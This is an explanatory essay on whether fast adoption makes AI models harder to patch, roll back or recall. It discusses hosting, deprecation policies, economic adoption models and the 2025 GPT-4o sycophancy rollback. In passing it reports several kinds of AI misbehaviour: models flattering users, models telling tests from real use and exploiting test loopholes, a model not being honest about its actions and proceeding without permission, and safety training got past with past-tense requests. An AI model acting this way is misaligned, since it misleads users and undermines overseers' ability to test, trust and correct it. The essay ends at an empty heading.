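# Does fast adoption make AI models harder to recall or patch?

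## How AI models are released, changed and withdrawn

AI models regularly reach the public with faults that testing missed. A developer that learns of such a fault can change the model, restore an earlier version, or withdraw it. A common worry is that fast adoption, the quick spread of a model to users, products and organisations, makes these corrections harder, because by the time anyone finds the fault, too many people may depend on the model for its developer to change or withdraw it. How far this is true depends on the kind of correction and on whose computers the model runs.

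### The parts of a release

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the best-known models are hosted, which means the weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed cloud company controls. Some people send requests to these models through an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses often use an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. A developer can also make a model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, as Google does with its Gemma models.

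The developer of a hosted model usually runs it with standing instructions that the user never sees, filters (often called classifiers) that catch dangerous requests, a router that directs each request, and sampling logic that picks the next word from the probabilities the model produces. The developer can change any of these without changing the model's weights. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

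A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can name in their software to "lock in a specific version of the model", in the words of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. An alias is a name that the developer can switch to a newer snapshot without the customer doing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a new version behind the alias chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time with advice to use a different model for production work. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names at every release and gives two weeks' notice.

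A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot. Anthropic says it is "a common misconception" that claude-sonnet-4-6 updates automatically.

A developer can move every customer on an alias to a repaired version overnight, but customers on a snapshot chose it to avoid such automatic changes. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot, and it releases any updated version under a new name. A repair to the weights therefore reaches those customers only when they edit their own software to use the new version, either by choice or because the old snapshot has been withdrawn.

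### Patch, rollback, deprecation, retirement, recall

Five terms describe most of what a developer can do with a model already in use. These actions differ in who takes them, what happens to existing copies, and what the user still has afterwards.

| Term | Who acts | Existing copies | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: a change to the model, its instructions or its filters that corrects a fault while the model stays in service | The developer; for an open-weight model, also each holder of a copy | The hosted service changes; downloaded copies stay as they were until their holders update them | The same model, behaving differently |
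| Rollback: replacing the current version with an earlier one | The developer, or a customer that switches its own software back | The newer version leaves service, though the developer can keep it | An older version, with its older faults |
| Deprecation: notice that a version will go on a stated date | The developer | Nothing happens to them yet | The same model and a deadline |
| Retirement: the planned removal of a version from service | The developer | Requests to the hosted version fail | The recommended replacement |
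| Recall: taking a model out of use because of a fault or an order | The developer, sometimes because a government requires it | Use of every copy is supposed to end | A fallback, if somebody prepared one |

OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, 2026. Three days later it patched them, without changing their names, to fix an image-encoding bug that had degraded their understanding of pictures. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations and retry the work the bug had affected, so even a welcome, early patch created some work for customers.

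Rolling a chatbot back can mean little more than sending requests to the previous version. An AI agent is harder to roll back because it acts on other systems and may keep a memory between tasks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a recovery may have to restore: the earlier configuration, a compatible memory format, the matching versions of tools and APIs, feature flags and routing. If the newer version wrote to outside systems, someone may also need to make compensating transactions there. Some effects cannot be undone, and the paper recommends identifying the actions that cause them before switching the new version on.

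Providers first announce that a model is deprecated and later retire it, and the time between the two varies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. For instance, Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and removed it from the API on 5 August.

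Retirement is also not always final. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring one back. OpenAI tells developers that some may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud sell access to Claude and set their own retirement dates, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it on its own platforms. However, OpenAI customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own data, lose their version when the base model is shut down.

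A recall differs from a retirement in its reason and, usually, in how much warning customers get. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for newer ones, and customers can plan for that. A recall starts from a fault or an order, and it may come before anyone has tested a substitute. A recall of a hosted model can be temporary. In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apologised for the disruption, and later restored access.

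### What EU law means by "recall" and "withdrawal"

The European Union's AI Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" more narrowly than everyday usage does. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a recall is any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already available to deployers. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under their own name, and a deployer is a person or body that uses it for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Amendments in 2026 added new definitions to *Article 3* but did not change those of recall and withdrawal.

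In the EU sense, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall applies to what has already been supplied. Ordinary English does not distinguish between the two, so a news story about a company "withdrawing" a model may describe either one. For a hosted model, the same command can do both, because users hold no copy that would keep working after the service ends.

Both definitions classify a measure by its aim, so a recall that fails to end anyone's use is still a recall. They also refer to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the general-purpose models inside them. ChatGPT is a system in this sense and GPT-4o is a model, so removing one model from an app that stays available does not neatly fit either definition.

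### Corrections that leave the model in service

Developers have options well short of removal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a list of them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They sort the options into five kinds:

1. Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
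2. Limits on frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of end users, or of applications built on the model.
3. Limits on capabilities. These include filtering outputs, shortening the amount of text the model can take into account, switching off fine-tuning, restricting how far the model can act by itself, and trying to remove a dangerous ability through more training.
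4. Limits on use cases. The developer can forbid high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions of the model, or cut its access to tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown. This runs from pulling the model off the market to cutting the power, destroying the model and its data, or barring redeployment until an independent review approves it.

A developer can combine these measures. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. The change makes AI agents practical for the first time, and they spread widely. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using the agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, such as emergency services. It keeps the limit for several months while it finds the culprits and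 adds further restrictions, all without changing the model itself.

Some measures on the list do less than their names suggest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method that rewards answers people prefer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but doesn't remove its ability to produce them, according to the same paper. Shutting down a model may also leave the developer with no safe version to roll back to, because it may have to withdraw previous versions too if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

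The list also has a large gap because it applies only where the developer or another upstream company controls access. The paper states this limit at the outset and describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that operate while a model is running, describes an off-switch with four settings: slow down access, suspend a particular customer, deprecate a version, and terminate the whole platform under specified catastrophic conditions. It counts four vendors that offer part of this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations responded to real incidents, has a separate category for restrictions that were actually imposed, which covers withdrawing or disabling a system or feature. Its example is much milder, and is a patch in the terms defined above: after criticism of how ChatGPT handled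 users in distress, OpenAI changed the way it answers questions about personal challenges and added reminders to take breaks.

### Three hard cases

OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available through the API. People who used the app got a newer model in its place, while companies that reached GPT-4o through their own software saw no change at that point. OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, calls this both a deprecation and a retirement, although on the company's developer pages a deprecated model keeps working until its shutdown date. The API versions had separate shutdown dates. The date for chatgpt-4o-latest was four days after the change in ChatGPT, and the date for the oldest dated snapshot was in October. A statement that a company has retired a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version and the means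 of access.

A new filter on unchanged weights is harder to classify as a patch or a rollback. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic sells them as two products because their filters differ. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Adding or tightening such a filter after release counts as a patch, because the service continues but behaves differently. For the requests it catches, though, the effect is close to a rollback, because the user gets an answer from the previous generation of model.

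This case also shows the limits of pinning a snapshot. Anthropic's guarantee covers the weights and configuration but not the safety classifiers, so a customer using a fixed version can still find that it declines a request it used to accept. This lets a developer correct faults even for customers who chose never to be updated. However, the dangerous ability remains in the weights, and someone who obtained them could run the model without the classifiers.

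If the developer of an open-weight model deletes the download page, new users can no longer get the model from its maker, which resembles a withdrawal in the EU sense. Existing copies keep running and their holders can pass them on, so the model has not been recalled in practice. The developer could ask holders to delete their copies, which is the aim of a recall, but could not enforce the request. Google came near this situation in late October 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Gemma of inventing news stories about her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its web tool for developers, but kept it available through the API, VentureBeat reported. Neither decision affected copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after weights are released as irreversible, and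 CFG, a European think tank, counts thousands of variants in circulation whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards.

### Having the option to correct

A developer can correct a fault in a model only if the correction is technically possible, reaches all copies, works in time, and has drawbacks the decision-maker will accept. A developer that can switch a model off may still not meet all four conditions. If any of them is not met, the faulty model stays in use somewhere. Adoption may affect each condition differently.

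Wide adoption should make it very little harder, technically, to withdraw or change a hosted model. A developer that controls the servers can stop answering requests whether a thousand people are sending them or a hundred million. Adoption matters more for undoing what the model has already done, because an agent that has worked for months inside many companies will have left more behind than one that ran for a week in a trial.

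A developer's ability to recall or patch a model depends on where the weights are stored. A hosted model can gain users while every copy stays on the servers of the developer and its cloud partners. With an open-weight model, the developer loses the ability to reach every copy as soon as one is downloaded outside its control. Faster adoption after that adds more such copies, which changes the scale of the problem more than its nature.

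When a model spreads quickly, a faulty version gets more use each day before it is corrected, and a six-month notice period would be far too slow for a serious fault. But with more users, someone might also notice the fault sooner.

Adoption seems most likely to make a recall harder by increasing the harm a shutdown would do. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to hurt businesses that have built on the model. It could break their applications and lead them to switch to the developer's competitors, and in some industries it could cause loss of life. A developer that can switch a model off in a minute may still decide to wait because of these consequences. A company considers lost revenue and angry customers, while a government that orders a recall does not lose that revenue and may accept a disruption that the company would have refused.

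## The argument that fast adoption weakens correction

The worry about fast adoption rests on four premises:

1. Some serious faults come to light only after release.
2. Adoption runs ahead of discovery, so many people already use the model when somebody finds the fault.
3. Each added copy, product or user raises the cost of correction or puts a copy out of the developer's reach.
4. That cost delays, weakens or prevents the correction.

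If all four are true, then the faster a model spreads, the less able its developer is to correct it when a fault appears. Many people go on to conclude that developers should release models in stages. That conclusion needs a fifth premise:

5. Slowing adoption saves more than it costs.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth. People who wait for a useful model go without its benefits in the meantime, and if it turns out to have no serious fault, they gain nothing by waiting.

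Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because people find some faults by using the model. Suppose a model gains 100,000 users a day, each user has one conversation a day, and a certain fault shows up after five million conversations. The fault shows up after ten days, when the model has a million users. If the model gains users four times as fast, the fault shows up after five days, when it has two million users, so the number of people using the model at discovery only doubles. But if the fault takes ten days to appear however many people use the model, that number quadruples to four million.

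Premise 3 covers two different problems, growing dependence on a model and downloaded copies that the developer can't reach. Premise 4 is mainly about dependence. The disruption caused by ending that dependence can delay a correction only if the person making the decision cares about the disruption.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a problem with controlling it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This problem became known as the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma.

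*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now everyone can see the harms, but change is difficult. Collingridge attributed this difficulty to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. His explanation is an early version of premise 3.

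He described control as costly and slow, a weaker claim than saying that people lose it altogether. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to put right.

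Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on detecting and correcting errors. In the early days of a technology, nobody can work out the right amount, for the same reason that nobody can predict the harms. People who could not foresee smog in 1908, for example, could not have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and when a problem is urgent it can be reasonable to choose a less flexible solution. Croy proposes only that some of the options under development should be corrigible, and that people should rely more on prediction as their knowledge improves.

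This is a good objection to any rule that developers should go slowly, but it is weaker when developers have already seen similar products fail. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge thought the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes could come from earlier decisions of the same kind, even when little is known about the new technology. The developer of a new chatbot has earlier chatbots to learn from, so it is less ignorant than a car maker was in 1908.

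### The value of waiting

Economists had already found a reason to delay some irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness for good, whereas a decision to leave it alone can be changed later. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has a value of its own because it lets them use what they learn.

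Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It gives an extra reason to wait only when there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. Even someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome should sometimes wait.

Publishing a model's weights resembles building on the land, because the developer can put it off but cannot take the weights back afterwards. Hosting a model is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because the developer can stop the service, but users may have reorganised their work around the model by then.

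Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption matters for AI because if people can learn about a harm only by going ahead, they learn nothing about it by waiting.

### Dependence on AI models

O'Brien and colleagues applied a version of premise 3 to AI models in 2023. They wrote that dependence will get worse as more users adopt a model and as people put it to more sensitive uses. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators may then press the developer not to restrict it. The number of users and the sensitivity of the uses are separate causes of dependence, so a model that a hundred million people use for party invitations could be easier to withdraw than one that a few hundred hospitals use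 to sort emergency patients.

O'Brien and colleagues point to two models that companies withdrew within days. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. The researchers say neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to pull models that many other products rely on.

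Tay and Galactica show that a company will sometimes withdraw a model quickly when little depends on it. Since little depended on either model, they can't show whether dependence would have stopped Microsoft or Meta from withdrawing them. Both models were also failing in public, so the companies had less to gain by keeping them running. A better test would be a popular model with a serious fault and many businesses built on it.

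### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) formulated the case for gradual adoption mathematically. They studied how a whole technology, such as generative AI, spreads through an economy.

In their economic model, every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, but nobody knows at the start whether this will happen. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back and continue to suffer the damage.

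Every year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, because a coming disaster would have some chance of arriving each year. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, and assume it would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Until a disaster arrives, the probability μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly arrival rate of a disaster that is coming.

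They then ask what a planner would do, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. In the main case, a disaster does at least as much damage in each sector as the new technology produces there. The planner should move a sector to the new technology when:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their numerical example |
|---|---|---|
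| Qₒ and Qₙ | Quality of the old and new technologies, which sets how much a sector produces | Equal at the start |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| gₒ and gₙ | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and new technologies | 2% for the old; 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future | 4% |
| μ | Current belief that a disaster will come | 20% at the start |
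| λ | Yearly arrival rate of the disaster, if one is coming | 5% |
| η | Probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Damage in the sector after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ | From 1 to 5, depending on the sector |

The left side is the sector's current gain from using the new technology. The right side is the expected loss, which is the current yearly chance of a disaster, μλ, times the probability of being stuck, η, times the cost of being stuck, shown in brackets. The first term in the brackets is the value of all the future output that the old technology would have produced. The second is the value of all future damage beyond what the new technology produces.

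The case for delay depends entirely on η, because η multiplies the whole right side. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one, even though the planner would consider a disaster just as likely.

Optimal adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do to them. At first, a disaster seems likely and the new technology is barely better than the old, so no sector should switch. As years pass without a disaster, one seems less likely and the new technology's advantage grows. Sectors then switch in order of potential damage, starting with the lowest. With the values in the table, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

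Faster growth brings the first adoption forward, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner, but the technology then takes longer to spread. Under the condition, with the same values, the first sector should switch after about 9 years at the higher growth rate and about 18 years at the lower one. By year 30, though, only 14% of sectors should have switched at the higher rate, compared with 29% at the lower.

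Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also means more of the technology's total benefit comes in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up little of it. The condition accounts for the first effect by dividing the net damage by ρ − gₙ, which multiplies the damage by about 71 at 2.6% growth and by 500 at 3.8%.

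The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The multiplier is so large because the growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption. The 50% chance of being stuck is an assumption that isn't based on any measurement, and the authors say that their conclusions "should be interpreted with caution". The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate how the condition works but have little value as forecasts.

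Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why adoption might be too fast without regulation. A company considers only the damage it suffers itself, so it switches earlier than the planner would want. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

In the economic model, switching back means abandoning a technology and returning to the old way of working. Recalling one AI model is a smaller change. A business may be able to move to a competitor's model or an earlier version, so it is less likely to be stuck, provided the alternative does not have the same fault.

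### Gans's reply

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which Arrow and Fisher also made, that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Gans (2024), in a draft of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use AI in the real world. If learning comes from use, delaying adoption delays both the benefits and the discovery of harms.

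His economic model has two periods, and in each one the planner chooses what share of possible users should adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share that has adopted it, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

For example, suppose that AI brings each user a benefit of 1 per period, and that harmful AI also does damage of 3. The planner's initial probability that AI is harmful, called the prior, is 0.3, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 times the first.

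If adoption is reversible, the planner should let everyone adopt immediately. The first period is worth 1 − (0.3 × 3), or 0.1. The planner then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 0.7 chance that it is safe and everyone carries on, gaining 1, and a 0.3 chance that it is harmful and everyone stops, gaining nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, for a total of 0.73. A planner who waits learns nothing in the first period and faces the same odds in the second, for a total of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

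If adoption is irreversible, early users have to continue in the second period even if AI proves harmful. Each of them then loses 2, the damage of 3 less the benefit of 1. Suppose a share x adopts first, and everyone else follows if no harm appears. The total value is:

0.1x + 0.9 × [0.7 − 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x²]

The 0.7 is the expected gain if AI is safe. The next term is the expected loss from harm that nobody noticed in the first period, and it shrinks as early adoption grows. The last term is the expected loss to early users who are stuck once the harm is known, and it grows with early adoption. The expression simplifies to 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x², which is highest when x is about 0.59.

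| Share adopting in the first period | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 59% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Everyone | 0.73 | 0.19 |

Irreversibility also lowers the highest risk at which immediate full adoption makes sense. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth (1 − 3p) + 0.9(1 − p), where p is the prior. This is positive as long as p is below about 0.49. If adoption is irreversible, bringing in the last few users at once must still add value, which requires 1 − 4.8p to be at least zero, so p can be at most about 0.21.

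Gans's January 2024 draft for referees gives different results for two of these calculations because of algebra slips. Its formulas give a reversible threshold of about 0.90 and a first-period share of 77%, but neither figure follows from the payoffs. The published version, Gans (2025), reaches the same main conclusions as the draft, that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption is reversible.

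Some early adoption can be worthwhile even when adopters can't go back. At a prior of 0.35, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good and would never adopt it if there were no chance to learn. But if people learn through use, the best choice is to let about 46% adopt in the first period, because the information is worth the expected loss.

The planner's best choice changes if a laboratory can look for harm before anyone adopts. With the earlier prior of 0.3, irreversible adoption and a 50% chance that the laboratory detects any harm during the first period, waiting for its result is worth 0.36, compared with 0.19 for immediate full adoption. Nobody should therefore adopt at first. Waiting remains the best choice as long as the laboratory has at least a 19% chance of finding the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by the journal Economic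 Policy, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

Which assumption is right probably depends on the fault. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Gans argues that laboratory tests are poor predictors of how people will change their behaviour in response to AI, for instance in schools. It would be much easier to test in a laboratory whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice than what five years of AI homework help does to students.

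That second kind of fault is also a problem for Gans, whose planner learns everything by the end of the first period if everyone adopts. If the harm takes years to appear, full adoption greatly increases exposure but adds little information. The result also depends on the size of the damage. If the damage is 2 instead of 3, the planner should let everyone adopt immediately even when adoption is irreversible.

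Staged rollout may be a middle course. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simple form of it in which a regulator first decides whether an algorithm can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, and then uses the results of any trial to release or withdraw it.

The losses from delay (premise 5) also depend on what others do. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), an economics blog post responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, argues that the case for going faster is stronger if a rival country has "less aligned" values. Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model has a single planner and no rivals. A country that slows down alone gives up some of the benefits and may still suffer some of the harm.

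### Why adoption might be irreversible

Neither economic model explains why people would be unable to stop using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a probability of being unable to stop. Their one example is that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Gans leaves the reason "unmodelled" and compares only the two extremes, where everyone can stop or nobody can.

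His payoffs can also cover the cases in between. With the original numbers, the best share of early adopters is 0.59 divided by the probability that an early adopter will be stuck, capped at 100%. If that probability is 80%, about 74% should adopt in the first period. If it is 50%, the figure Acemoglu and Lensman use, everyone should. The right speed depends heavily on this probability, which neither paper estimates.

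The two models also leave out the stronger claim in premise 3, that each new user can make correction harder for everyone. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster adoption leaves more sectors stuck when disaster comes only because more of them have switched. Each sector's chance of being stuck is fixed, regardless of how many others have switched. Both models show what follows if adoption is irreversible, but they are not evidence that fast adoption makes it irreversible.

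Genus and Stirling list three reasons besides entrenchment that Collingridge gave for why people lose control of a technology. Competition can lead everyone to improve the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts and organisations with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism. And some technologies come in large, expensive units that take years to build and rely on special infrastructure, which makes mistakes slow and costly to fix. Only entrenchment depends directly on how many people use a technology, so the other three could make a model hard to withdraw even if it had spread slowly.

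History offers some support for the idea that alternatives matter. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares several technologies that turned out to be harmful. Governments forced a move away from leaded petrol and from Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, although the replacements cost more at the time. Regulation also encouraged research that improved those replacements. Petrol cars were much harder to replace. People knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones, but a significant shift to electric cars began only recently. Similarly, nuclear power companies built on the light-water reactors developed for submarines, and other designs fell behind.

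All of these technologies were in wide use when people recognised the harm, so wide use alone cannot explain why some were easier to replace than others. One difference is how much else had to change. Drivers with suitable cars could simply switch to unleaded petrol, while electric cars needed better batteries and places to charge. Similarly, an AI model may be easier to replace if users have a fallback that does the same job without much extra work.

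"Stuck" can also mean two different things. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, so users are stuck with a faulty one only if the developer, or whoever else has the authority, decides that withdrawal would cost too much. The economic models treat these situations alike, but the second is easier to change. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible, possibly through changes to institutions and infrastructure. In Gans's two-period example, lowering the chance of being stuck from 100% to 50% raises the value of immediate full adoption from 0.19 to 0.46, with no change in how dangerous the AI is.

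## How late faults are found

Plenty of evidence supports premise 1, that some serious faults are found only after release. Premise 2, that models are widely adopted before their faults are found, is harder to judge, because heavy use exposes some faults within minutes while others stay hidden for months.

### Why testing misses faults

A developer can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the requests it will later receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion requests.

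Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a partial remedy. They measured the probability that a test prompt would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A model may refuse a prompt almost every time and still have a small chance of explaining how to make chlorine gas. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

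The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send, and often they don't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that people have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model's shutdown in June 2026 was also discovered only after release.

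Good test scores can hide a fault too. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

Even sound tests can miss faults if the product changes after they end. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find new ways to build on a released model, for example by connecting it to outside tools or writing software that lets it act as an agent. Small updates can also add risks if the developer doesn't assess each one. Other faults arise only when a model interacts with other models, systems or organisations, and tests before release can't fully reproduce those interactions.

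Models may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could run many more tests of the same kind and still miss a dangerous ability.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its most widely used model at the time, that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out just after the company withdrew the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025.

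Some of the results were comic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, describes a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT reassured the user that this wasn't wrong. Other results were dangerous, as when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry and ChatGPT supplied them.

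The fault came from training. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

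OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked problems such as deception, but mainly to measure progress and not to decide whether to launch.
- In a small trial with real users, called an A/B test, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off.

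None of the tests OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. The results were good but the experts were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to launch the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The faulty version was in use for about three days before the first patch and about five days before the rollback was complete.

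ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI still corrected the fault within days. This was an easy case because OpenAI controlled every copy and had the previous version ready. The update was also too new for many people to depend on it, and users kept the rest of ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew the update.

The episode also shows that a model can become widely used before its faults are found, even without a surge in demand. The developer of a popular product can send an update to all its existing users as fast as it chooses, without having to attract them first. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

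A bigger A/B test would probably not have caught the fault. The flattery was common enough for a few experts to sense it, but the trial mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattering answers, at least at first. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour, including deception, to block a launch even when the numbers looked good. Its decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, was in line with that promise. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about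 what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. So testing catches some serious faults before anyone outside the company depends on the model.

### Faults that took weeks or months to find

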